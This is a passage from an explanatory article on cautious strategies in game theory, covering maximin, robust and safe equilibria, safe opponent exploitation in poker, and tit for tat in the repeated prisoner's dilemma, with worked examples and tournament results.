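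### Which opponent the guarantee is for

Aumann and Maschler's examples set off a short exchange in the journal *Management Science*. P. T. Taylor replied in 1972 with a note that described minimax in its title as "rehabilitated". Davis (1974) followed with *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, which discussed Aumann and Maschler's challenge to matters that, in Davis's words, "had long been considered settled". Maschler and Aumann (1974) answered both critics in the same issue, in *Response to Taylor's "Resolution of a Paradox"*.

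Forty years later, *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explained why a cautious player's plan changes. In its example, someone has to guess whether a quantity is 0 or 1, knowing that it is 1 with probability 2/3. Before guessing, they observe a signal without knowing how it relates to the quantity. When planning ahead, the cautious choice is to ignore the signal and guess 1, which is wrong a third of the time. Once the signal arrives, whatever it is, the probability that the quantity is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. The cautious choice is then to guess at random, which is wrong half the time.

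Grünwald and Halpern treat this as a game against a bookie, who picks the probabilities from those that the player thinks possible. If the bookie must pick before the signal appears, guessing 1 is right both before and after the signal. If the bookie picks after seeing the signal, guessing at random is right both times. They argue that there is no real inconsistency, because a player who changes plans has switched from one game to the other. They add that learning the signal can leave the player worse off in the game where the bookie learns it too.

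Likewise, in the coin game, if Row sees A and switches to Safe, Row is guarding against a Column who has also seen the coin and would play right in A and left in B. Against that Column, Safe would have been the best plan from the start, with a guarantee of 1. But Column cannot see the coin, so 2 is the correct guarantee for Row's original plan.

Their analysis also gives a condition under which a cautious plan stays cautious when the player recalculates after the signal. The player has a set of probabilities they think possible for the signal, and another set for what follows each signal. The condition, which economists call rectangularity, is that every combination drawn from these sets is also possible. The coin game fails this condition because Column's choice cannot depend on the coin. "Column plays right in A" is possible and so is "Column plays left in B", but the two together are not.

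This is a reply to the charge that maximin contradicts itself, but it gives Row no new guarantee. A Row who has seen A and stays with Risky can still get 0, and can rely only on Column's ignorance and good sense to avoid it. Outside games with explicit rules, it may also be unclear which bookie to imagine. Grünwald and Halpern point out that in most practical situations nobody is trying to hurt the player, who prepares for the worst simply because the probabilities are unknown.

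### When the other player's payoffs are hidden

Hidden information often concerns what the other player wants. In 1967 and 1968 Harsanyi proposed modelling this by giving each player a type, which fixes their payoffs. Chance draws the types with probabilities that all players know, and each player sees only their own type. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type of each player chooses a strategy that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the other players' types do. The coin game has this form, with the coin drawing one of two types of Row.

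The earlier example, in which Column's T is 5 with probability *h* and 2 otherwise, becomes a game of this kind if chance draws Row's T in the same way. A player is greedy if their T is 5 and friendly if it is 2. Greedy players always defect. If friendly players cooperate, a friendly Row is in a stag hunt with a partner who cooperates with probability 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.2, for example, Row's expected payoff is 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. Cooperating is better whenever *h* is below one half, so it is then a Bayesian equilibrium for friendly players to cooperate and greedy players to defect. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium.

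Row's own estimate of *h* is not enough for this calculation. Suppose Row thinks that one player in five is greedy, but Column thinks that three in five are. A friendly Column will then defect, and Row, who expected 2.4, gets nothing. Row therefore needs to know what Column thinks of Row, what Column thinks Row thinks of Column, and so on. Harsanyi's method ends this regress by assuming that both players start from the same probabilities and know that they do. This is a mild assumption when both can work out the same odds, as with a deck of cards, but two strangers with different experiences of other people have no obvious reason to start from the same probabilities.

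A friendly Row can use maximin without knowing any probabilities, and defecting guarantees at least 1. But Row may earn less this way than with good information. If *h* is 0.2 and friendly players cooperate, defecting earns 0.6 points less on average than cooperating.

Robust games, which Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced in 2006, lie between these approaches. Players know only the range in which the payoffs fall. Each player chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff over that range, given the others' strategies. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy meets this condition.

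Two friendly players in the stag hunt might know only that mutual cooperation pays between 2.4 and 3.6. Each plans for the worst case, 2.4, which is more than the 2 from defecting on a cooperator, so mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium. Neither needs to know how likely the different payoffs are, and each can predict the other's best replies, because both plan for the same worst case. If the range starts at 1.8 instead, a player's best reply to a cooperator is to defect for a sure 2, which forgoes 1 point if cooperation would have paid 3. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) calls the profit lost this way the opportunity cost of uncertainty, and studies how equilibria change as the range widens from zero to its maximum.

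Robust play is cautious about payoffs but still trusts the other player. In the example with a worst case of 2.4, a player who cooperates gets 0 if the other defects, so cooperating does not guarantee the security level of 1. A robust player gives up Harsanyi's averages but does not gain the maximin player's protection against a partner who is irrational or playing a different equilibrium.

Players can also be cautious about the probabilities themselves. In *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players* (2016), players consider a set of possible probability distributions over the payoffs and prepare for the worst of them. With a suitable choice of set and of the players' attitude to risk, the model reproduces any finite Nash, Bayesian or robust game. It leaves out private information, but the friendly Row can apply the same caution. Row might know only that *h* is between 0.1 and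 0.4. If friendly Columns cooperate, Row gets at least 1.8 on average from cooperating and at least 1.6 from defecting, and so cooperates. If *h* could be as high as 0.6, these minimum averages fall to 1.2 and 1.4, and Row defects.

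## Allowing for some irrationality: Chicken, a security game and poker

Maximin play prepares for the worst possible opponent, while equilibrium play assumes a rational one. A player who is unsure which they face can weight the two by how likely each is. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) supposes that the opponent is hostile with probability ε (epsilon) and rational otherwise. A hostile opponent responds to the player's strategy by doing whatever hurts the player most, even if it also hurts them, while a rational one plays a best reply to it. In a safe equilibrium, the player's strategy is in turn a best reply to this mixture of opponents.

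If ε is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. If ε is 1, the player faces an enemy and plays maximin. Ganzfried's full definition gives each player a separate ε, but someone working out their own strategy would normally set theirs to zero.

Ganzfried doesn't think most irrational opponents are malicious or stupid. They may see different payoffs or have calculated a different equilibrium. The hostile opponent represents the worst case for all of them. This assumption is more pessimistic than Ismail's optimin criterion, which guards only against moves that benefit the opponent.

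### Chicken

Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each can swerve or drive straight on.

| | Column: swerve | Column: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Column goes straight with probability *z*, Row expects −*z* from swerving and 1 − 11*z* from going straight. These are equal when *z* is 0.1, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves 90 per cent of the time, and each averages −0.1. The maximin strategy is to always swerve, which guarantees −1. The equilibrium mix could average as low as −1.9.

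A hostile Column always goes straight, because that is worse for Row whatever Row does. Suppose ε is 0.05, so Column is hostile 5 per cent of the time. A rational Column then goes straight only one time in 19, which brings the overall chance that Column goes straight to 10 per cent. Row faces the same chance as before, so swerving 90 per cent of the time is still a best reply.

Once ε is above 0.1, Column goes straight more than 10 per cent of the time even if every rational driver swerves, so Row's only best reply is to always swerve. A rational Column can then safely go straight every time, and Row's payoff falls from −0.1 to −1.

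The threshold of 0.1 assumes that rational drivers know how many drivers are hostile and swerve more often to compensate. If rational drivers still went straight 10 per cent of the time, the overall chance of meeting a driver who goes straight would be above 10 per cent for any positive ε, and Row should always swerve. A low ε also doesn't settle which equilibrium to play. Row always swerving while a rational Column always goes straight is a safe equilibrium at every ε, and Row always going straight while a rational Column always swerves is one whenever ε is below 0.1.

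### Defending three targets

In Ganzfried's second example, a defender guards one of three targets and an attacker strikes one. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defend 1** | 4, −3 | −1, 1 | −7, 2 |
| **Defend 2** | −5, 5 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 |
| **Defend 3** | −9, 1 | −1, 8 | 9, −4 |

The table below shows how the defender's safe equilibrium mix depends on ε. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, gives the defender's average payoff if the attacker plays whatever is worst for the defender.

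| ε | Defend 1, % | Defend 2, % | Defend 3, % | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.314** | 31.4 | 46.6 | 22.0 | −3.06 |
| **0.314 to 0.569** | 44.4 | 36.7 | 19.0 | −1.77 |
| **Above 0.569** | 61.4 | 1.3 | 37.3 | −0.96 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium mix and the last is the maximin mix. Against the mix in the middle row, a hostile attacker does equally well by striking target 1 or target 3, and a rational attacker by striking target 2 or target 3. Hostile attackers all strike target 1 when ε is low, and rational attackers all strike target 2 when ε is high.

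But the defender gains nothing from using the first two mixes. In all three ranges, hostile and rational attackers together strike the targets with probabilities 16/51, 22/51 and 13/51. Against those probabilities every defence averages −0.96, which is also what the maximin mix guarantees. As in Harsanyi's situation, equilibrium gives the defender no more than the guarantee, so the defender might as well play maximin whatever ε is. In Chicken, by contrast, trusting the other driver is worth up to 0.9 points.

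Ganzfried proves that every finite game has a safe equilibrium for every ε. For two players, the proof treats each player as two players, one hostile and one rational. The resulting four-player game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and that equilibrium corresponds to a safe equilibrium of the original game.

Finding a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (PPAD-hard) as long as ε is below 1. If each player is given an extra action that pays both players less than anything in the original game, whatever the other does, hostile players always choose it and rational players never do. The rational players' strategies in any safe equilibrium then form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so a fast method for finding safe equilibria would also find Nash equilibria quickly. Small games are still manageable. Ganzfried's exact method took under a second on average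 for two players with 20 actions each, but nearly eight minutes for three players with five actions each.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a hostile Column defects, because that lowers Row's payoff from 5 to 1 if Row defects and from 3 to 0 if Row cooperates. A rational Column also defects, since defection is dominant.

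The hostile and the rational opponent both defect, so defecting is Row's best reply whatever the value of ε.

In the stag hunt, where T is 2 instead of 5, a hostile partner still defects, but a rational one cooperates if Row does. Row should cooperate only if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate, so mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as ε is below one half.

### Where epsilon comes from

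Ganzfried suggests that players set ε from prior beliefs about the opponent or knowledge of the field. A player meeting a stranger once may have little of either. In Selten's game, A should rely on B only if B chooses badly less than 3.6 per cent of the time. Bad choices made up 2.2 per cent of the total across all versions of Beard and Beil's experiment, but 19 per cent in Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn's sessions in Paris. A should therefore rely on B if ε is set from the first experiment, but not if it is set from the second.

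Ganzfried also suggests choosing a larger ε where lives are at risk, as in driving or national security. This seems to count the danger twice, because the payoffs already include it. If the payoff for a crash in Chicken were −100 instead of −10, the threshold for always swerving would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, so Row would become more cautious even with the same ε.

One advantage of the method is that a player needs only a rough estimate of ε. In Chicken it is enough to know whether ε is above or below 0.1, and in the prisoner's dilemma no estimate is needed. A player can also limit the possible loss directly, without estimating a probability. In Zhang and Morsky's *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control* (2024), players set the lowest average payoff they can accept, then choose freely among the strategies that guarantee it.

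One of their examples is an unfair version of matching pennies. If Column plays the first action with probability *q*, Column averages 3*q* − 1 against Row's first action and 2 − 5*q* against Row's second. The maximin choice is *q* = 3/8, which guarantees an average of 1/8. A Column who only wants to avoid losing on average can choose any *q* from 1/3 to 2/5. If Column expects Row's first action and chooses 2/5, Column averages 1/5 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Players still have to set a limit on their losses, but they usually know more about how much loss they can accept than about how a stranger thinks.

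### Restricted Nash response in poker

Poker researchers had been limiting losses in this way since the early 2000s. Equilibrium play is safe in two-player poker, which is zero-sum, but it wins too little from weak opponents. A best reply to a predicted opponent wins more if the prediction is right but can lose heavily if it is wrong. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) proposed considering only strategies that can lose no more than a set amount, and choosing the one that does best against the predicted opponent. McCracken and Bowling also called this amount ε, but it is a payoff, not a probability. The calculation was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors.

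In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) introduced a faster method, the restricted Nash response. The player first builds a model of the opponent from past hands. The restricted Nash response is the player's equilibrium strategy in a modified game where, in each hand, the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play anything, without the player knowing which. If *p* is 0, it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if *p* is 1, it is a best reply to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with an equally good worst case does better against the model.

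Rock-paper-scissors shows why this is worth doing. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and the model predicts that the opponent will always play rock.

| Value of *p* | Response | Average if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/3** | Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| **1/3 to 2/3** | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| **Above 2/3** | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The middle response gets two thirds of the possible winnings for a third of the risk.

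The same pattern appeared in two-player limit Texas hold'em poker. Johanson and colleagues built responses to seven poker programs and played each response against all seven and a near-equilibrium program. They chose *p* so that each restricted response could lose only about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand, measured in a simplified version of the game, compared with 750 for a player who always folds. The table gives winnings in the same unit for three of the programs. The "overall" columns average all eight opponents.

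| Program modelled | Best reply, against it | Best reply, overall | Restricted response, against it | Restricted response, overall | Near-equilibrium, against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PsOpti4** | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| **A60** | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| **A80** | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 overall, beating the averages of three of the seven restricted responses. A restricted response still does worse when its model of the opponent is wrong. The restricted response to A80 averaged 11 against the other seven opponents, compared with 58 for the near-equilibrium program. The best reply to A80 lost an average of 318 to those seven.

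A player with several responses can avoid much of this loss by switching between them. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four restricted responses and let it learn during a match which one worked best. In 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that had not been used to build the responses, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. The same program did poorly against them when it was given four best replies instead.

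### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can still lose, on average, up to its limit. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) looked for a way to profit from mistakes in a repeated zero-sum game without ever risking the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) recounts that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured this was impossible.

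The solution uses what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts. An opponent gives a gift by playing something that is not a best reply to the player's equilibrium strategy, so the player expects to win more than the value of the game. The player keeps a running total of gifts, starting at zero. In each round, the player picks the best reply to the predicted opponent among the strategies that risk no more than this total, then adds the round's expected payoff minus the value of the game to the total. Because the total can never fall below zero, the player's expected payoff over the whole match is at least what equilibrium play guarantees. In a more patient version, the player sticks to equilibrium until the gifts cover the full risk of a best reply.

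Ponssard's small poker game illustrates the amounts involved, if the players show their cards after each deal. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is to call a third of raises. If player 1 drops a high card instead of raising, this gives player 2 a gift of 5/3 points on average. Player 2 might then guess that this timid opponent never bluffs, and want to drop after every raise. Player 2 can lose an average of 1 point a deal by always dropping, compared with 5/6 in equilibrium, so the risk is 1/6 of a point a deal. The gift covers that risk for ten deals. If the guess is right, player 2 saves an average of 1/3 of a point on each of them.

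Players do not have to choose an ε here, because the opponent's mistakes set the limit. But in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the opponent cannot give any gifts. Every action is a best reply to playing each action a third of the time, so the running total stays at zero even against an opponent who always plays rock. The method also needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can calculate for the largest forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini adapted it to approximate equilibria by measuring gifts against the worst case of whatever strategy the player starts with, so the guarantee is only as good as that strategy.

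Later work relaxed the demand for perfect safety. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows that a player can accept a fixed total loss, which does not grow with the length of the match, and still learn to do almost as well as the best single strategy in hindsight. With that small allowance, a player can exploit even an opponent who always chooses rock. Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, require only that adapting to an opponent should not make a strategy easier to exploit than it already was, and they recalculate the strategy during play.

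In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) choose *p* from evidence about the opponent. Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action and treats a deviation from equilibrium as real only when it is statistically clear. It then calculates responses for several values of *p*, works out the most that each could lose to a perfect opponent, and plays only those whose maximum loss is within a budget set by the user. A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the winnings, but the possible loss stays within the budget.

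Against one opponent who strayed slightly from equilibrium at many points, a *p* of 0.5 gave 46 per cent of the best reply's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, the program won 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for firm proof before exploiting an opponent fully. A simple mix of the best reply and equilibrium play went over the budget almost 14-fold. The program can be too slow for short matches, which in a larger version of the game often ended before it had confirmed any deviation. The user still has to choose the budget.

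### Predictions in games that are not zero-sum

A selfish opponent and a hostile one behave the same way in a zero-sum game, but not in other games. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) explains why the poker methods run into problems in those other games. If the opponent has a punishing move that hurts the player equally whatever the player does, all the player's strategies have the same worst case, and a limit on losses excludes none of them. A restricted Nash response may have several equilibria to choose from, and relying more on the prediction can lower the player's payoff even when the prediction is right.

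Their method has one setting for each kind of doubt. The player assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability *w* and otherwise plays a best reply to the player's own mix. The player then picks the mix with the highest expected payoff among those whose worst-case payoff is within *r* of the security level. This mix is quicker to calculate than a safe equilibrium, because the player only has to solve one linear program for each of the opponent's actions and keep the best result.

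In Chicken, the second setting can raise Row's payoff. Suppose Row has no prediction, so *w* is 0. If *r* is less than 0.9, Row can't go straight often enough to make a selfish Column swerve, so Row always swerves and gets −1. If *r* is 0.9, Row can go straight 10 per cent of the time. Column then does equally well by swerving or going straight, and would do strictly better by swerving if Row went straight slightly more often. Row's average against a selfish Column rises from −1 to about 0.1. This works only if Column somehow knows Row's mix. Damer and Gini acknowledge that nobody in the game moves first, and use the assumption as a convenient way to prepare for an opponent who predicts well.

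### Opponents who respond to the method itself

In a repeated game, an opponent can learn how a player adapts and take advantage of it. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) gives an example from a version of Chicken. If both drivers swerve, they get 0.5 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. The security level is 0.25. If Column always goes straight, a Row who always learns the best reply will end up swerving every round, which gives Row 0.25 a round and Column 1. If they took turns going straight, each would average 0.625 a round.

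The LAFF algorithm works through a list of strategies in order of how much each could earn. It first tries to learn a best reply, then presses for its own best deal, then enforces a fair deal by punishing departures from it, and finally plays maximin. It moves to the next strategy when its average earnings fall clearly short of the current strategy's target. If it detects that the opponent is holding it below a fair payoff, it stops giving way and enforces the fair deal.

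DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's average shortfall from a benchmark shrinks towards zero against three kinds of opponent: one with a fixed and fair way of responding to recent moves, one who learns best replies, and an unpredictable one. Each kind has its own benchmark, which for the unpredictable opponent is the security level. They also prove that, with high probability, a bully keeps earning less than it would have under the fair deal.

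LAFF guarantees the security level only against unpredictable opponents who would not earn more than their fair share from its maximin play, because an opponent who earned more might be exploiting it. Resisting a bully in Chicken means sometimes crashing for a payoff of 0 when swerving would have guaranteed 0.25, so a player who insists on that guarantee in every round can't also make bullying unprofitable.

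Measuring success is also difficult when opponents react. The usual measure compares a player's earnings with what another strategy would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. But as *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out, a different move in the first round could have changed everything the opponent did afterwards. DiGiovanni and Tewari give a simple example, taken from earlier work, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One opponent always cooperates, and another cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. In a long game, a player does best by always defecting against the first and cooperating with the second. But the player can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends the second opponent's cooperation.

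## Tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Defecting is the dominant strategy in a single prisoner's dilemma, but when the same two players meet many times and see each other's moves, a player's best strategy depends on what they expect the other to do. Against an opponent who always defects, the best reply is to always defect. Against an opponent who plays grim, which means cooperating until either player defects and then defecting for ever, the best reply in a long game is to cooperate, at least until the end is near.

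Always defecting remains the cautious choice, because it guarantees at least 1 point a round, or *N* points over *N* rounds. No strategy can guarantee more, because nobody earns more than 1 point a round from an opponent who always defects. The security level of the whole game is therefore *N*. Two players who both always defect get *N* each, a third of what they would earn by cooperating throughout.

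A player who uses tit for tat gives up almost none of this guarantee. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

### A loss of at most one point

A tit-for-tat player earns less than 1 point only in a round where they cooperate and the opponent defects, which gives them 0. If this happens in the first round, they earn 1 point less there than always defecting guarantees. After that, they cooperate only if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, so every later 0 comes straight after a 3 or a 5. Those two rounds together give at least 3 points, more than the 2 that always defecting guarantees. All other rounds give at least 1 point, so the total over *N* rounds is at least *N* − 1 whatever the opponent does.

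The tit-for-tat player's total is exactly *N* − 1 only if the opponent defects in every round, and it is higher otherwise. If the opponent alternates between defecting and cooperating, for example, the tit-for-tat player earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, an average of 2.5 per round.

Always cooperating has no such protection. The table gives a player's total over 200 rounds.

| Player's strategy | Opponent always defects | Opponent plays tit for tat |
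|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 200 | 204 |
| **Tit for tat** | 199 | 600 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 600 |

A tit-for-tat player can gain 396 points by risking 1. If the players know which round is the last, each can gain 2 more points by defecting in that round, and backward induction extends this reasoning to every earlier round.

Tit for tat also limits how far the opponent can get ahead. An opponent who takes advantage of a tit-for-tat player gains 5 points on them. The tit-for-tat player then defects until the opponent cooperates, and wins back the 5 points in that round. The tit-for-tat player is therefore always either level or 5 points behind. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that such a player can never finish ahead. This matters only to someone who wants to beat the opponent as well as score points.

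The payoffs determine how close tit for tat comes to being safe. A tit-for-tat player loses P − S when the opponent first defects. Later defections cause no overall loss if T + S is at least 2P, because the opponent must give the player T before exploiting them again. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the condition holds, since 5 is more than 2. But the first loss can be large. Rapoport and colleagues reprint a game from a 1965 study in which T is 50, R is 1, P is −1 and S is −50. A player betrayed once in that game loses 49 points and needs 25 rounds of mutual cooperation to make up for it. People cooperated only 26.8 per cent of the time in that game, the lowest rate among the study's seven versions.

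### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to know which strategy earns the most against a variety of opponents. In 1979 he invited researchers who had written on the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs for playing it. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Axelrod ran the contest five times to make the scores more reliable.

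Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who was not a co-author of the 2015 paper, submitted it. The runner-up averaged 500, and the random program came last with 276. Tit for tat's lowest score was 225, above the 199 that the strategy guarantees, and no opponent outscored it by more than 5 points in a match.

The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for a program that never defects first. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points from each other, so their order depended on how they did against the rest. Axelrod called two of the less cooperative programs "kingmakers" because they had the most effect on this order. Tit for tat earned 597 points against one of these, Downing, while five of the other seven nice programs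 earned 271 or less.

Axelrod then published an analysis of the results and invited entries for a second tournament. It drew 62 programs, and the random program brought the total to 63. Players did not know how long a match would last. The rules gave each move a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, for a median length of 200 rounds, but Axelrod drew five lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Tit for tat won again, although the entrants knew it was the program to beat. Axelrod put its success down to being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear".

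#### Other fields, other winners

The second tournament's programs survive, and Knight, Campbell and colleagues got them working again for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). Many of the programs choose partly at random, so the result of a single tournament depends partly on luck. In 25,000 re-runs, tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the time, and a program by Otto Borufsen, originally third, won 31 per cent. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat, but it can escape long exchanges of defections and stops cooperating with opponents that seem to play at random. The program that came second in 1980 fell to twelfth, possibly because Knight and colleagues corrected a programming error.

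Tit for tat did well partly because of the programs it played against. Programs in the second tournament cooperated 75 per cent of the time on average, probably because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit for tat. Knight and colleagues added strategies from a library of 209 that had not taken part. With one newcomer, tit for tat won in 85 per cent of cases, and with four it won in 75 per cent. When all 209 joined at once, it did not make the top 16. Most of the top programs had been trained by machine learning, and these cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. In another tournament, with 176 strategies, described in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit for tat did not win any of 50,000 repetitions.

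Rapoport and colleagues changed the format of the first tournament instead. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42 per cent of cases, but won only 11 per cent of the tournaments. The original runner-up won 30 per cent. This result shows that the kingmakers mattered, but it makes tit for tat look worse than it was. About 85 per cent of the finalists were nice programs, which score between 594 and 602 against each other, so when only nice programs reached the final, a few points out of 600 decided the winner.

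Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of opponents they outscored. Tit for tat came last because it can never outscore its opponent in a match. A player who cares only about their own points has no reason to use that ranking.

A tournament score is an average over a particular set of opponents, so it cannot show which strategy is best against all of them. The loss bound holds for any set of opponents.

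### What mistakes do to tit for tat

In the tournaments, programs never made a move by mistake. Suppose Rowena and Colin both play tit for tat and Rowena defects once by mistake. In the next round Colin copies her defection and Rowena copies his cooperation. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. This lasts until one of them makes another mistake, which is as likely to start a run of mutual defection as to restore cooperation.

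In a long enough game between two tit-for-tat players, even very rare mistakes greatly reduce the payoffs. Each player copies the other's last move, and every mistake flips the move being copied, so eventually any given move is as likely to be a defection as a cooperation. The four possible outcomes of a round then occur equally often, and each player averages 2.25 per round, as if both chose at random. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, the average has already fallen to about 2.4 by round 100.

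Mistakes do much less harm to the guarantee. A mistaken defection earns at least 1 point, and a mistaken cooperation loses at most 1 point. Against an enemy, tit for tat therefore earns at least *N* − 1 minus the number of mistaken cooperations.

One repair is generous tit for tat, in which a player always cooperates after cooperation but forgives a defection with some probability *f*. Forgiving too often would let an opponent profit from defecting. An opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points at first, and loses 3 in the next round if the player does not forgive. Defecting brings no net gain in a long game as long as 3(1 − *f*) is at least 2, so *f* can be as high as one third. At that level, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes.

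Win-stay, lose-shift can also restore cooperation after a mistake. A player using it repeats their last move if it earned 3 or 5 and changes it if it earned 0 or 1. If both players use it and Rowena defects by mistake, she earns 5 and defects again, while Colin earns 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating two rounds after the mistake.

Both repairs reduce the guaranteed payoff. An opponent who always defects exploits generous tit for tat in a third of rounds, and win-stay, lose-shift in every second round. The table compares the strategies in a long game.

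| Strategy | Guaranteed average per round | After one mistaken defection between two users |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 1 | Mutual defection as before |
| **Grim** | 1 | Mutual defection for ever |
| **Tit for tat** | 1 | Alternating defections |
| **Generous tit for tat, *f* = 1/3** | 2/3 | Cooperation after two retaliations on average |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1/2 | Cooperation after one round of mutual defection |
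| **Always cooperate** | 0 | Cooperation at once |

Tit for tat's loss stays at 1 point however long the game lasts, but the losses from the two repairs grow with the number of rounds. Over 200 rounds, tit for tat guarantees 199 points, generous tit for tat guarantees an average of about 133, and win-stay, lose-shift guarantees 100.

Win-stay, lose-shift has a further weakness with these payoffs. An opponent who always defects against it alternates between earning 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the same as cooperating. If the game might end at any time, defecting is strictly better because the 5 comes first. If T were below 5, always defecting would earn less than cooperating in a long enough game. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) studied populations in which successful strategies spread and players sometimes make mistakes. Under certain conditions, win-stay,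 lose-shift could withstand any set of rival strategies from a wide range of starting points, but grim could not.

When Knight and colleagues re-ran the second tournament with 1 per cent of moves going wrong, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and several programs from the middle of the ranking rose to the top. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because many entrants would have allowed for mistakes if the rules had included them. Even without mistakes, generous tit for tat finished one place ahead of the ordinary version when the researchers added it and other newer strategies to the field.

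### Two thresholds when nobody knows the last round

Many real relationships have no known last round. In the usual model, the game continues after each round with a fixed probability *d*, so it lasts 1/(1 − *d*) rounds on average. When *d* is 0.75, for example, the average is four rounds.

Suppose the other player uses grim. Cooperating throughout earns an average total of 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good when

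$$\frac{3}{1-d}\;\ge\;5+\frac{d}{1-d},\qquad\text{that is, when } d\ge 0.5.$$

When *d* is below this threshold, no threat can make cooperation worthwhile, because grim already uses the harshest punishment available. Above it, two grim players are in equilibrium, but so are two players who always defect, as they are at every value of *d*. So, as in the stag hunt, trusting the other player's rationality is not enough to decide whether to cooperate.

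Tit for tat is a milder punishment, so it needs a higher *d*. An opponent can defect once, accept one round of retaliation, and then return to cooperating. This earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, which is better for the opponent unless *d* is at least 2/3. But when *d* is above 2/3, a tit-for-tat player who has just suffered a defection would do better to forgive it than to start a series of alternating retaliations. Tit for tat is therefore not subgame perfect in Selten's sense.

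The equilibrium threshold assumes that the player is sure the other will play grim. Now suppose the other plays grim with probability *x* and otherwise always defects. If the other plays grim, the player gains (4*d* − 2)/(1 − *d*) on average by playing grim too instead of always defecting. If the other always defects, playing grim loses exactly 1 point, as tit for tat does. Playing grim is therefore better when

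$$x\;>\;\frac{1-d}{3d-1}.$$

When *x* is one half, this requires *d* to be above 0.6. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either of the two strategies, so 0.6 is the risk-dominance threshold. Replacing grim with tit for tat gives the same numbers, because both earn the same against each other and against a player who always defects.

| Continuation probability *d* | Average number of rounds | Chance of a grim partner needed to make cooperating pay, % |
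|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 2 | 100 |
| **0.6** | 2.5 | 50 |
| **0.75** | 4 | 20 |
| **0.9** | 10 | 6 |

At *d* = 0.75, a player who tries cooperating risks 1 point to gain 4, so a 20 per cent chance of meeting a grim partner is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Player A in Selten's game needed to be more than 96 per cent sure of B, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a player with serious doubts about the other can still do best by cooperating first.

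### Which threshold predicts what people do

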